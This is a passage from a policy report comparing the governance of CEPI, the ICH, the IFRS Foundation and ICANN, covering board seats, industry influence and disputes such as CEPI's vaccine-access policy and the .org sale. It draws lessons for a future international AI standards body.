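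The companies had a lot to offer CEPI. Its *Preliminary Business Plan* (2016) named six multinationals that were already working with it and noted that only a handful of firms understood the newest ways of making vaccines. The companies also stood to gain. GlaxoSmithKline was leading a proposal for a dedicated epidemic-vaccine organisation, one of the top five technology proposals in a WHO consultation, and one of its executives sat on the board that would help set CEPI's funding priorities.

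The permanent board that CEPI announced in January 2018 had no seats for company representatives (CEPI, 2018). Of its 12 voting members, eight were independent and four represented investors, CEPI's term for its funders. But one of the independents, Rajeev Venkayya, ran the vaccine business of Takeda, a Japanese drug company and one of CEPI's six early partners. Another, Joanne Liu, was international president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that had criticised Gavi's pneumococcal subsidy.

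Independent members of CEPI's board thus do not formally represent an employer, but they may have ties to industry. A later list from CEPI includes David Reddy, who joined the board while running a non-profit malaria research organisation but had since become head of the international drug-industry federation. Members must use independent judgement and declare their interests, but the board can authorise a conflict. Under a similar definition, an AI developer's executive could hold an independent seat, so outsiders would learn little from the label alone.

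CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) reserve three voting board seats for governments or international organisations that invest and one for non-profit investors such as foundations. The Investors Council, which represents all contributors to CEPI's general fund, elects these four members. Most board decisions need a simple majority of those attending, and the chair has a casting vote. The eight independent members can therefore pass an ordinary decision even if all four investor members vote against it.

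Some decisions need nine votes, which is three quarters of the whole board. These include removing a member for serious misconduct, borrowing money and merging with another organisation. The eight independents are one vote short of that threshold, so the four investors can block these decisions if they vote together.

Investors have a stronger check on large grants. The Investors Council must approve any single proposal above $100 million before the board makes the final decision, so it could block one even if all eight independents supported it. Changes to the articles need the support of two thirds of all CEPI's members, meaning its voting board members and the Investors Council, plus separate majorities of the independents and the council. Everyday business does not require these separate majorities.

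CEPI's foundation seat can pass from one foundation to another, whereas Gavi reserves a place for the Gates Foundation. CEPI announced that Katey Owen of the Gates Foundation had succeeded Alex Pym of the Wellcome Trust. Owen, who has one vote, has contacts among both funders and companies. She previously held senior posts in the drug industry and was also responsible for Bill Gates's dealings with pharmaceutical chief executives.

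CEPI's board elects its own independent members. A board committee nominates them, and its terms of reference (CEPI, 2026) require it to cooperate with the Investors Council so that the members' skills complement each other. The sitting independent members have enough votes to elect new ones without the investors' support, and they customarily serve up to ten years. This arrangement insulates them from pressure by funders and companies, but it also prevents outside constituencies from replacing a member who ignores their interests.

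### The dispute over access to vaccines

CEPI's first equitable access policy, from its interim period, set out in some detail what companies had to promise in return for funding. Lawyers from WHO, the Wellcome Trust and MSF helped to draft it. According to MSF (2019), the policy included commitments to affordable prices, openness and the use of intellectual property, such as patents, in ways that would widen access to CEPI-funded vaccines.

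The transparency requirements were among the stricter ones. CEPI would publish a summary of each agreement, covering access obligations, shared risks and benefits, and intellectual property. It could withhold a summary only for an exceptional reason and with the board's approval.

Vaccine makers, especially multinational companies, objected that the policy was too prescriptive. *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020) gives CEPI staff's own account, including why CEPI thought it had to revise the text. CEPI publicly defended the revision by saying that the first policy had become a barrier to working with partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. Some of the companies CEPI needed most were large and had profitable products elsewhere, so they could turn down its money.

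During 2018 the staff worked on a replacement. MSF suggested an advisory committee of experts to independently review contracts with companies. The draft that went to the board in October no longer required board approval before CEPI could withhold a summary, and MSF objected. Liu's term on the board ended after that meeting.

According to *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* (Ravelo, 2019), the policy that the board adopted in December was shorter and weaker still, and left out many of the earlier details on prices and intellectual property. Under the new text, the secretariat would summarise agreements for the board but did not have to publish the summaries. MSF pointed out that the board would see them only after CEPI had signed the agreements. By then, a member who objected could not change the terms.

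Only seven voting members attended the December meeting. That is the minimum for a full 12-seat board under the present articles, and with seven present, four votes would be enough to pass a policy. CEPI's spokesperson answered that all members had received the text in November and could comment on it. Gagandeep Kang, one of the absent members, said the board had discussed the policy extensively and that the short version still committed CEPI fully to access. Her account makes it harder to blame the change on poor attendance, but it does not resolve the complaint about missing details.

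MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) accused the board of giving in to industry and objected that the secretariat would write the detailed guidance in secret. Outsiders could have checked contracts against a public rule on prices, but with only a general principle and confidential guidance, they had to trust the negotiators.

The board stood by the new policy in March 2019. KFF's *CEPI Board Addresses MSF Concerns Over New Equitable Access Policy* reported CEPI's argument that a policy based on principles, rather than rules, would let its staff fit the terms to each project. Jane Halton, the board's chair, promised that CEPI would regularly publish details of how its agreements would achieve access. Her promise went further than the written policy, but it let CEPI choose which details to publish.

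MSF also complained that Venkayya, the Takeda executive, chaired the committee looking for Liu's replacement. Its adviser Katy Athersuch asked whether anyone would let MSF choose the industry's representative. CEPI replied that Venkayya worked with four other committee members, including people from the Gates Foundation and the German government. Because Liu had sat as an individual, no rule required CEPI to find another member from civil society. The Global Fund's bylaws would have reserved such a seat for civil society to fill.

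By March 2020, CEPI had set up a board committee on equitable access that reviewed the content of all funding agreements, and MSF said this gave it reason for cautious optimism. The policy itself had not changed. CEPI had accepted part of MSF's idea for contract review, but gave the work to its own board instead of an independent panel.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the flexible policy on a large scale. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* found that CEPI had remained strongly committed to access while varying its contract terms between partners. Vaccine developers such as Novavax and Clover took on different obligations from a supplier of glass vials, for which a rule on vaccine prices would have made little sense. Meanwhile, governments offered companies separate deals to secure doses for their own populations, which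 weakened CEPI's bargaining position.

The *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements* (2022) found that the most successful agreements were with universities and smaller or newer companies. These partners probably needed CEPI's money more than the multinationals did. If so, the finding supports both sides of the earlier dispute, because strict terms might have driven large companies away and flexible terms did not get the best results from them.

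The same review recommended adding a civil society representative to the access committee. Sam Halabi, who led the review, said in Devex's *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* that the public and business sectors were already well represented. The committee's current terms of reference, which CEPI (2026) approved in March, reserve no seat for civil society, although the board may add outside experts as voting members. The committee must publish summaries of its meetings. Its secretary is the executive director of access and business development, so the official who prepares its work is also responsible for CEPI's dealings with companies.

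## The ICH: regulators and drug companies writing standards together

At the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), drug companies help write the rules for testing their own products, but only regulators vote on the final text. The ICH's guidelines cover how to test, manufacture and monitor medicines. Unlike Gavi, the Global Fund and CEPI, the ICH awards no grants. Its members argue over which studies a company must carry out before selling a product and how to do them properly, and an AI standards body would have to decide similar questions.

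### From a conference to a Swiss association

Before 1990, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat studies, because each regulator had its own requirements. In April 1990 the three regulators and the associations of research-based drug companies in those regions founded the ICH, then called the International Conference on Harmonisation. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), the founders wanted to end this duplication, including unnecessary tests on animals.

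The early ICH gave regulators and industry equal weight. Each of the three regulators and three industry associations sent two people to a steering committee, which chose the subjects and set the standards. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* reports that the international federation of drug manufacturers housed the secretariat in its Geneva head office and initially paid for it. Industry's time, money and motivation were critical to the ICH's early successes, according to *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa*. One of those successes was the Common Technical Document, a single format for applications to sell a new drug. The ICH produced nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade.

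Critics objected that industry representatives were chairing committees that set regulatory standards. In 2012 the ICH reserved the chair for regulators and gave them the final say on adopting guidelines. In October 2015 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law. According to *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), the aims of the change included separating the regulators' role in decisions more clearly from that of the firms they regulate, admitting more countries and relying less on industry money. Fees from all members would replace the old funding, although members still pay for their own experts to attend.

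All members sit in the Assembly, which makes the main decisions and tries to do so by consensus. A smaller Management Committee manages the finances, supervises the working groups and recommends new topics. After its expansion in 2018, the committee had eight regulators and five industry associations.

No company has its own seat at the ICH, because an industry member must be a global association. The associations may send company staff to represent them. In 2021 a vice president of Eli Lilly represented the European association, and a Roche executive represented an American biotechnology association. The Gates Foundation, which has a reserved vote at Gavi, was only an observer at the ICH that year. Observers can attend the Assembly but have no vote and no automatic right to put experts on a working group.

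The small Geneva secretariat organises meetings, records decisions, tracks progress and advises on procedure, while the members' experts write the guidelines. It therefore has less opportunity to shape the rules than CEPI's staff had in the dispute over access to vaccines. But a member that cannot spare experts has little influence on the drafts.

### One guideline, from proposal to national rules

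The E6 guideline sets out good clinical practice, meaning how to design, run, record and report trials on people. The ICH issued it in 1996 and added to it in 2016. Its third version, E6(R3), went through the full procedure.

| Stage | What industry does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Proposes topics and helps to rank them | The Assembly by consensus, or regulators alone if it votes |
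| Step 1: first draft | Helps to write it | Experts from all the members in the working group |
| Step 2a: approval of the draft | Takes part in the decision | All members, by consensus |
| Step 2b: release for consultation | No vote | Regulators |
| Step 3: consultation and revision | Comments and helps to revise | Regulators' experts sign the revised text |
| Step 4: adoption | No vote | Regulators |
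| Step 5: national rules | Supports compliance | Each regulator for its own territory |

Any member or observer can propose a topic. Each party on the Management Committee, including the industry associations, ranks the proposals, and the committee sends its recommendations to the Assembly. The Assembly accepted E6(R3) as a topic in June 2019. If members had disagreed, the regulators could have settled the matter by majority vote, after considering industry's views in good faith. By 2021 no topic had needed such a vote. The voting record cannot show whether regulators and companies wanted the same topics or whether proposals that industry disliked failed in the committee.

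A small informal group then wrote a concept paper defining the problem and the scope of the work. According to *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020), the European Commission asked its clinical trials group to review the paper in November 2019, and five member states replied.

Next, a working group of up to 25 people starts drafting. The three founding regulators must take part and may each appoint two experts, while most other members may appoint one or none. These rules come from *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), an internal manual of the American medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The European drug-industry association, EFPIA, had more than 60 experts on ICH groups in September 2024. The FDA has about as many places, with two on each of some 30 groups.

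A rapporteur leads the scientific work and may come from industry. In 2024, two rapporteurs came from EFPIA. Since the 2015 reform, a regulatory chair has supervised the timetable and the procedure. If the rapporteur is not a regulator, the chair also calls regulators-only meetings to discuss the draft.

Step 1 ends when experts from all the members sign the draft. The FDA's expert may sign only after scientists and, where necessary, lawyers elsewhere in the agency have reviewed it. Senior officials then have two weeks to raise any major objection. In Step 2 the whole Assembly approves the draft by consensus, and the regulators approve it again on their own. Lindström-Gommers explains that regulators can vote without industry if the Assembly cannot agree on a guideline. Companies can therefore delay a draft more easily than stop it.

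In Step 3, each regulator publishes the draft in its own country or region and invites comments, usually for 60 days in the United States. The working group, including industry's experts, discusses the comments and revises the draft, but only the regulators' experts sign the result. University researchers and patient groups can submit comments, while industry associations can also help decide how to respond to them.

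The regulators adopted the main text of E6(R3) in January 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025). In June 2026 they adopted a second annex, which covers newer trial designs such as those that use data from routine care, according to Swissmedic's 2026 report of the same title.

In Step 5, regulators adopt the guideline, and its legal force varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency endorses the text, and the agency usually publishes it six months before it takes effect. Japan turned E6 into a ministerial ordinance, according to *Survey Results and Recommendations from Japanese Stakeholders for Good Clinical Practice Renovation*. The FDA issues ICH texts as guidance, which is not legally binding. It may make only minor edits, such as changing British spelling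 to American, because anything more would need every member's approval again. American officials who dislike a rule therefore have to object while the working group is still drafting it.

### Uptake, speed and cost

Regulators that join the ICH accept a duty to implement its guidelines. They must have applied three, including E6, before joining, and then have five years to apply five more. High uptake among members is therefore partly due to the entry rules, which exclude regulators that cannot or will not apply the guidelines.

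Common guidelines have removed some differences between countries. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* finds that a guideline on how gene therapies spread through the body reduced the differences between American, European, Japanese and Canadian requirements. But it finds that regulators still differ substantially over manufacturing, clinical evidence and faster routes to approval. Even when members agree on a guideline, some may be unable to apply it. The ICH adopted a guideline on changes to drugs after approval even though critics had called it incompatible with EU law, according to Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes*.

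The work is slow. E6(R3) took about five and a half years from choosing the topic to adopting the main text, and seven years including the second annex. It may have taken longer than most guidelines because it applies to almost every kind of drug trial.

It is harder to show that the guidelines produce better medicines or safer trials. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* argues that no empirical evidence supports the widespread adoption of E6. It also reports that monitoring trial sites can raise the cost of some trials by 30 to 40 per cent or more. Companies can pass this cost on to buyers if the drug succeeds, but a university testing an old, cheap drug usually cannot. An international standard can therefore spread an expensive requirement to many countries before anyone has measured its benefit.

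### Whose interests the guidelines served

A more serious charge is that industry shaped the evidence behind the rules. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world of pharmaceutical carcinogenic risk assessment* examines new tests that use genetically engineered mice to check whether a drug causes cancer. Before regulators could rely on these tests, someone had to validate them by showing that they predicted the risk well enough. Government agencies, including the US National Cancer Institute, had often helped validate the older long-term rodent studies. For the new tests, regulators let industry control the validation, and 30 companies, mostly drug makers, provided the core funding.

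The paper treats this control as a sign of capture. This does not mean the new tests were unsafe, and companies had good reason to pay for research they needed. But whoever runs the validation chooses which comparisons to make and supplies the evidence the drafters rely on. Giving regulators the only votes at Step 4 does not solve this problem unless they can also repeat the studies or commission their own.

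The *Barriers* paper criticises regulators and industry for agreeing E6's monitoring rules without consulting enough academic experts on trial methods. *Stakeholders' views on the most and least helpful aspects of the ICH E6 GCP guideline* lists other criticisms of E6, including difficulty applying it in low- and middle-income countries and a lack of transparency. In 2013 RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, called the ICH somewhat opaque because it published no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings.

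That year the ICH began to publish agendas, reports of its steering committee's meetings and the working groups' plans. It grew from eight members and two observers in 2015 to 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026. Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH: Assembly Meeting 2025*. The entry rules still make it hard for poorer countries to join, because a regulator must first have attended at least three meetings in two years and supplied experts to working groups, all at its own expense.

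Drafting remains more concentrated than membership. In May 2021 the eight founding and standing members, five regulators and three industry associations from rich countries, supplied 441 of the 759 experts in working groups (58 per cent). A new member can vote on adoption immediately, but it needs years of training and hiring before it can influence many drafts.

Patients have gained less, and they have no vote on the guidelines. When the ICH was taking shape in the late 1980s, the founding regulators considered WHO best placed to represent patients. Fernand Sauer, a former European Commission official who helped found the ICH, now argues that patient organisations should participate directly. Other contributors to the anniversary publication doubted this, because the subjects are so technical and no group could represent patients worldwide. The ICH lets global patient organisations apply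 to become observers, and in November 2025 it released a draft guideline on studying patients' preferences. European regulators also held a workshop on E6(R3) with patient and consumer representatives in June 2020, early enough to affect the draft.

### Would joint drafting work for AI?

The ICH depends on regulators' power over the market. A company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator in each territory approves it, so it has good reason to follow even guidance that is not legally binding. Companies also want to stay in the working groups, because regulators could write rules without them. Regulators have only some of this power over AI. The European Commission can demand information and order recalls under the law behind the EU's code of practice, but the American government's AI testing centre cannot keep a model off the market. An American developer could therefore help write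 an international standard and then ignore it at home.

Regulators at the ICH also know enough to disagree with the companies. The FDA has scientists in every working group and others reviewing drafts. Medicines regulators read confidential applications from competing firms, so they see failures that a company's competitors might never learn about. The UK's AI Security Institute has staff with comparable technical skills, but few other governments have anything similar, and developers still control access to their unreleased models. The EU's AI Office could gradually build a similar view across companies from the reports developers send it, if those reports are detailed enough for outsiders to compare.

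Drug companies accept common rules partly because they can save money by using one set of studies and one application format in several markets. AI developers would gain in the same way, since they sell much the same model in many countries and would rather test it once. The saving is smaller for now because few governments require such tests. The ICH's founders were merging rules that companies already had to follow, whereas an AI body would often write the first rule on a subject, and a developer that faces no rule in its largest market may prefer not to have one.

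The ICH's pace would not suit AI. When it began revising E6, the old version still applied and most trials worked in much the same way. Five and a half years is long enough for several generations of AI models. An AI body could copy the structure of E6(R3), which puts general principles in one text and details in annexes, and update the annexes separately. But it would have to be much faster than the ICH, whose second annex came 17 months after the main text.

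Industry associations may also do less to limit a single firm's influence in frontier AI. The ICH's industry members represent many companies with different products, so one firm's wishes carry less weight, but frontier AI has far fewer developers. An association of so few could easily end up defending its largest members' position, and smaller firms would need their own representatives, as makers of generic drugs have at the ICH.

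Rival states can cooperate on some technical subjects. China's medicines regulator joined the FDA on the ICH's Management Committee in 2018, and both help oversee the same working groups. But rules for drug trials reveal little of military value. A detailed test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks could show another government which attacks work, so officials in Washington and Beijing would probably share much less about such tests.

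## The IFRS Foundation and ICANN: private rule-makers and public oversight

Regulators cast the deciding votes at the ICH, but not at the IFRS Foundation, which sets accounting standards, or at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet names. These two organisations are private non-profits, yet companies follow their rules across much of the world. Accounting standards bind companies once a country writes them into law, while ICANN's rules bind the companies that sign contracts with it. In 2008 the IFRS Foundation made a major decision that European finance ministers had pressed for, and in 2020 ICANN made one that California's attorney general had pressed for.

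### The three tiers of the IFRS Foundation

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), one of the IFRS Foundation's two independent expert boards, decides how companies should measure what they own, owe and earn. The other, the International Sustainability Standards Board, covers climate and similar disclosures. Companies and governments can comment on drafts, but the board members make the final decisions.

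The middle tier has 22 Trustees, who serve renewable three-year terms. They appoint the members of both boards, raise funds and check that the boards follow their own procedures. The IFRS Foundation bars them from technical matters. A Trustee who dislikes a draft rule on bank loans may ask whether the IASB consulted properly, but may not ask for a different rule. Every five years the Trustees must hold a public review of the whole structure.

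The Trustees answer to a Monitoring Board of capital market authorities. Its founding members included the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Japan's Financial Services Agency. The IFRS Foundation's *Trustees and Monitoring Board agree updated MoU* (2023) sets out the Monitoring Board's role. It helps nominate Trustees and approves their appointment, according to IAS Plus' *Overview of the structure of the IFRS Foundation, IASB, and ISSB*. The Monitoring Board cannot veto or rewrite a standard, whereas the SEC must approve most rules of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation.

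Former regulators will soon hold the top posts in the two lower tiers. Steven Maijoor, who once led the EU's securities regulator, will chair the Trustees from January 2027, and the Monitoring Board has approved his appointment, according to ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles*. Sam Woods, the new IASB chair, was a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Neither man represents his former employer, but both know how governments approach financial rules.

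The foundation gets its money from public authorities, accounting firms and sales of publications and licences. The largest accounting firms audit companies against the IASB's standards, so they care about the details. Because the Trustees raise the money, the experts who write the standards do not have to ask those firms for it. The experts may still know who contributes, and losing a large contributor would affect the whole organisation.

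For years the separation was weaker at the top of the staff because the IASB's chair was also the foundation's chief executive. This made one person the chief executive of the body that supervised him, according to a book chapter published by O'Reilly. After a review, the Monitoring Board recommended splitting the two jobs and separating the staff who draft standards from those who support oversight, according to The Accountant. A managing director now runs the foundation's finances and daily operations.

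### How an accounting standard becomes law

The IASB cannot make companies use its standards. According to Eduyush's *IFRS Regulatory Framework* (2026), a guide from a training company, more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use them, though countries differ in how fully they adopt the text.

In the EU, a 2002 regulation made the international standards compulsory for the group accounts of listed companies. The European Commission must still endorse each new standard, with member states and the European Parliament involved, before it becomes EU law. The EU can refuse a standard or leave out part of it. In 2004 it left out part of IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments that caused the trouble in 2008.

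The United States helps to oversee IFRS standards through its regulator's seat on the Monitoring Board, but American companies follow a separate set of rules, US GAAP.

### October 2008: a new rule in a week

Under fair-value accounting, a bank reports certain assets at their current market price, even if it has no plans to sell them. Suppose a bank holds bonds for trading that were worth €90 million on 1 July 2008 and €70 million on 30 September. It must report a €20 million loss for the quarter. If it could move the bonds into the category for loans at their July value of €90 million, later falls in the market price would no longer count, unless the bank expected the borrowers not to pay. The €20 million loss would disappear from that quarter's accounts.

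American rules, unlike the IASB's, allowed such moves in rare circumstances. As markets collapsed in the autumn of 2008, EU leaders complained that this difference put European banks at a disadvantage. On 7 October the EU's finance ministers called for an end to it, according to a Commission statement published by Mondo Visione.

The IASB normally publishes a draft and waits for comments. This time the Trustees let it suspend that procedure, and it completed the change in about a week without publishing a draft, according to a KPMG briefing in The Philippine Star, *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008). It issued the amendments on 13 October and backdated them to 1 July. The Commission had endorsed them by 16 October, according to IAS Plus' *EC endorses IAS 39 reclassification amendment* (2008).

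The haste left the starting date unclear, and the IASB had to issue a corrected text in November. According to IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008), the clarified rule let a bank that reclassified an asset before 1 November apply the change from 1 July or any later date. A bank that reclassified afterwards could apply it only from the day it did so. In late October, a bank could therefore look back over almost four months of prices and pick the date that suited it best. The European Commission had to pass another regulation to bring the correction into EU law.

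Banks made heavy use of the change. The audit firm Mazars studied 12 European banks and found that 11 had reclassified assets. According to Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39 on reclassification*, these banks moved almost €111 billion out of the trading category and €190 billion out of another fair-value category, and so avoided reporting €13.5 billion of losses in market value.

The IASB had reasonable grounds for the change. Prices in a panic can be a poor guide to what borrowers will eventually pay, and American banks already had the option. Banks also had to publish their third-quarter accounts within weeks, so a normal consultation would have come too late. But the IASB didn't have to let banks choose a date with hindsight. One fixed date for everyone would have been fairer, and even a few days of public comment might have exposed the problem.

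The pressure continued after the IASB had acted. In IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008), the Commission promised further changes by the end of October, "by all legal means if necessary", and noted that member states wanted to rethink how standards were set. The IASB stressed in its press release that governments should permit the amendments "rapidly and without modification". It had good reason to worry, because the EU could have written its own version and ended the common standard. By giving way, the IASB kept the text uniform but also showed governments that a threat could work.

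The Trustees, who were supposed to protect the procedure, waived it. Keeping them out of technical matters did not help much, because their procedural decision to drop the consultation changed the technical result.

The Monitoring Board began work on 1 February 2009. Regulators had proposed a similar body in 2007, so the October episode was not its only cause. It was mainly a response to the criticism that the Trustees chose their own successors. It also gave governments a regular way to raise concerns, which may have made public threats less necessary. But the reform did more for the foundation's accountability than for its independence, because the EU could still reject a standard and the Commission gained a formal say over who became a Trustee.

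An AI body will sometimes have to act quickly, for example after an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion. Its rules could let it shorten the consultation but not skip it, and an emergency standard could expire after six months unless the body readopted it through the full procedure.

### ICANN: rules by contract

A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .org, and registrars sell those names to the public. ICANN signs contracts with both and coordinates the root zone, the internet's central directory of endings. A registry's names work only if its ending is in that directory, so it has a strong reason to accept ICANN's terms. AI developers don't have the same reason to accept a standards body's terms, because they can release a model without an entry in any such directory.

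ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) put the private sector in charge of policy work and define that sector broadly to include academics, civil society and ordinary users. They also state that no government has given ICANN regulatory authority.

ICANN's board has 16 voting members. A Nominating Committee chooses eight, groups within the ICANN community choose seven, and the president holds the last seat, according to BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims*. Directors must act in ICANN's interests and do not represent whoever chose them.

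The Nominating Committee has 18 voting delegates:

| Who selects them | Delegates |
|---|---|
| At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual internet users | 5 |
| Business users, large and small | 2 |
| Registries | 1 |
| Registrars | 1 |
| Internet service providers | 1 |
| Intellectual property interests | 1 |
| Non-commercial users | 1 |
| Governments | 1 |
| Country-code registries, such as those for .uk or .de | 1 |
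| Four technical groups | 4 |

The registries and registrars under contract with ICANN choose only two of these delegates directly, although the wider business groups choose another four. Delegates serve two-year terms, which cannot be consecutive, and cannot accept a board seat while on the committee. Unlike CEPI's board, which elects its own independent members, ICANN's directors cannot pick their successors, but they do appoint the committee's chair, who has no vote.

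Governments take part in ICANN mainly through its Governmental Advisory Committee. If no government formally objects to the committee's advice, the board can reject it only with at least 60 per cent of its votes, as Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* explains. On a full board of 16, that means ten votes. The board must then seek a solution that both sides can accept. A single formal objection removes this protection, so a government that fails to persuade the others can still weaken their advice.

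### Money from the companies under contract

ICANN earns most of its income from the registries and registrars whose contracts it enforces. For the financial year that began in July 2026, ICANN (2026) set the registrars' main fee at $0.20 per transaction and charged them a further $3.8 million between them. Another 10 million registrations or renewals would bring in $2 million from the main fee. Growth in domain sales helped raise ICANN's funding forecast for the previous year from $149.8 million to $161.4 million, according to the trade news site Domain Incite.

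Registrars also vote on their own fees. Approval requires a majority of those voting, and the registrars in favour must have paid at least half of all registrar fees in the previous year, so a few large registrars can have more influence than thousands of small ones. In July 2025, 99 of 2,447 eligible registrars voted and 85 approved the fees, according to NicNames' *ICANN Registrars Approve FY26 Registrar-Level Fees Following Majority Vote* (2025). Those 85 had paid about 92 per cent of the total.

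This income frees ICANN from annual appeals to governments and foundations, and no single donor can threaten to withdraw its funding. But ICANN earns more when the industry sells more names, and domain owners, who ultimately bear the cost, have no vote on the fees. If an AI body charged developers for each model tested, its income would likewise grow with the number of models tested. This might encourage it to approve more models, or to require more tests than safety justified.

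### The community's powers since 2016

The US government formally oversaw ICANN until October 2016. The Empowered Community then became ICANN's main overseer, according to Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab*. The Community's five members represent internet-address organisations, country-code registries, generic domain names, individual users and governments.

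The Empowered Community can appoint and remove directors, dismiss the whole board except the president, reject budgets and block changes to the bylaws. It can also take ICANN to independent review, where outside arbitrators decide whether the board or staff broke ICANN's rules. A decision normally needs at least three members in favour and no more than one against, so any two members can block it.

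Governments have a full vote here, except when other members challenge a board decision that followed the governments' consensus advice. A challenge that would normally need four supporters then needs three. This prevents governments from pressing the board into a decision and then using their vote to defend it.

The community has hardly used its stronger powers and has mostly approved board appointments and let budgets pass. ICANN's board adopted the latest budget on 3 May 2026, to take effect on 1 July unless the community petitioned against it. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* reported that the board also suspended its duty that month to start some of the regular accountability reviews while a working group reconsidered the system. The pause was meant to reduce overlapping reviews, but it leaves the community's volunteers to do more of the work of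 spotting problems.

### The attempt to sell .org

Charities and other non-commercial groups are the best-known users of .org. In 2002 ICANN awarded the registry to the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, which created the Public Interest Registry (PIR) to run it. In 2019 ICANN renewed PIR's contract and removed a 10 per cent cap on annual price rises. It had received more than 3,000 comments against the change and six in favour.

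On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society announced it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt. The Internet Society wanted an endowment to fund its main work of widening access to the internet. It said Ethos would keep PIR's managers and consult non-profits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and 26 other organisations objected within days. CircleID's *EFF and 26 Other Organizations Send Letter to Internet Society* (2019) reports their concern that charities short of money would have to pay higher fees or give up the addresses people knew them by. The EFF also feared that PIR might suspend websites at the request of companies or governments. Internet pioneers set up a non-profit cooperative as an alternative owner. Reuters' *Internet pioneers oppose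 the .org domain sale of control* (2020) reports that one of Ethos's advisers was a recent former head of ICANN, which added to suspicion of the deal.

PIR offered legally binding commitments to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to its policies on free expression and users' data.

ICANN could stop the sale because PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, though ICANN could not refuse unreasonably. ICANN's staff sent PIR three rounds of questions, and the two sides extended the deadline four times. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the sale. His office supervises charities in California, where ICANN is legally based, and can check whether they keep to their founding purposes. Becerra (2020) pointed out in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*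 that ICANN's articles commit it to promoting the global public interest in a stable internet. He argued that the debt and the lack of information about Ethos put that stability at risk.

ICANN and PIR extended the deadline a fifth time the next day, and on 30 April the board refused consent, with one director recused as a precaution. The reasons given in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) included the debt, the loss of PIR's non-profit status, Ethos's lack of experience and the secrecy about its investors. The board also distrusted the Stewardship Council, because PIR's own board would approve the council's members and could make the council beholden to PIR's owners. The same objection would apply to a safety council if an AI developer could approve its members.

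The board wrote that Becerra's letter supported its decision but did not determine it. Hundreds of non-profits and ICANN's own user committee had already raised some of the same concerns, so the board might have refused without the letter. But the letter carried a threat that the other objections lacked. The trade site Domain Name Wire pointed out that if ICANN had approved the sale, Becerra could have taken action that went beyond this one deal. Ethos complained that the refusal set "a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

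The price limits, by contrast, were not restored, although Namecheap, a registrar, challenged their removal through independent review. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had broken its rules by leaving the decision to staff instead of the board and by not making the process open enough. The panel could recommend that ICANN reconsider, but it did not reinstate the limits. In November 2024 a board committee recommended keeping the contracts without them. The next year a California court declined to order talks with the registries (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*).

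### What the two designs leave exposed

The IFRS Foundation gives companies no vote on standards and keeps fundraising away from the people who write them. This protects well against a company that wants a favourable rule, but less well against a large government that can refuse to adopt a standard. An AI body would be even more vulnerable, because the US government could free most of the industry from a standard by rejecting it.

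ICANN's contracts apply without a separate law in each country. No single government can rewrite them, and no company can buy a board seat. Domain owners have much less protection. ICANN removed price limits even though thousands objected, and its staff can make important policy choices by treating them as routine contract work. An AI body could reduce that risk by listing the decisions that always need a board vote, such as raising a danger threshold or exempting a developer from a test.

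Because of where ICANN is incorporated, one American state official also had more influence over .org than almost any national government. His intervention helped non-profits around the world, but another official might have favoured a local company. Gavi similarly needs a Swiss authority's approval to change its statutes. The founders of an AI body would have to choose a country with courts and charity regulators that both developers and rival governments could accept, which might rule out the places where most developers are based.

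## AI bodies where companies and foundations already have seats

In several organisations, AI companies and foundations already sit on the same board or contribute to the same budget. None of these organisations can bind developers to its rules the way ICANN can bind registries by contract, and none gives governments a vote on safety standards. Their members have still had to settle some of the questions an international standards body would face, such as how many seats companies should get and who counts as independent of them. The European Union's code of practice is a useful comparison because the EU consulted companies at length but gave them no vote.

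### Partnership on AI: half the seats for companies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They wanted it to recommend best practices for the field, and each would have a representative on its ten-member board, according to Fortune (2016). After Apple joined, the board had six directors from companies and six from civil society, universities and philanthropy. Google and DeepMind, its London laboratory, shared a seat.

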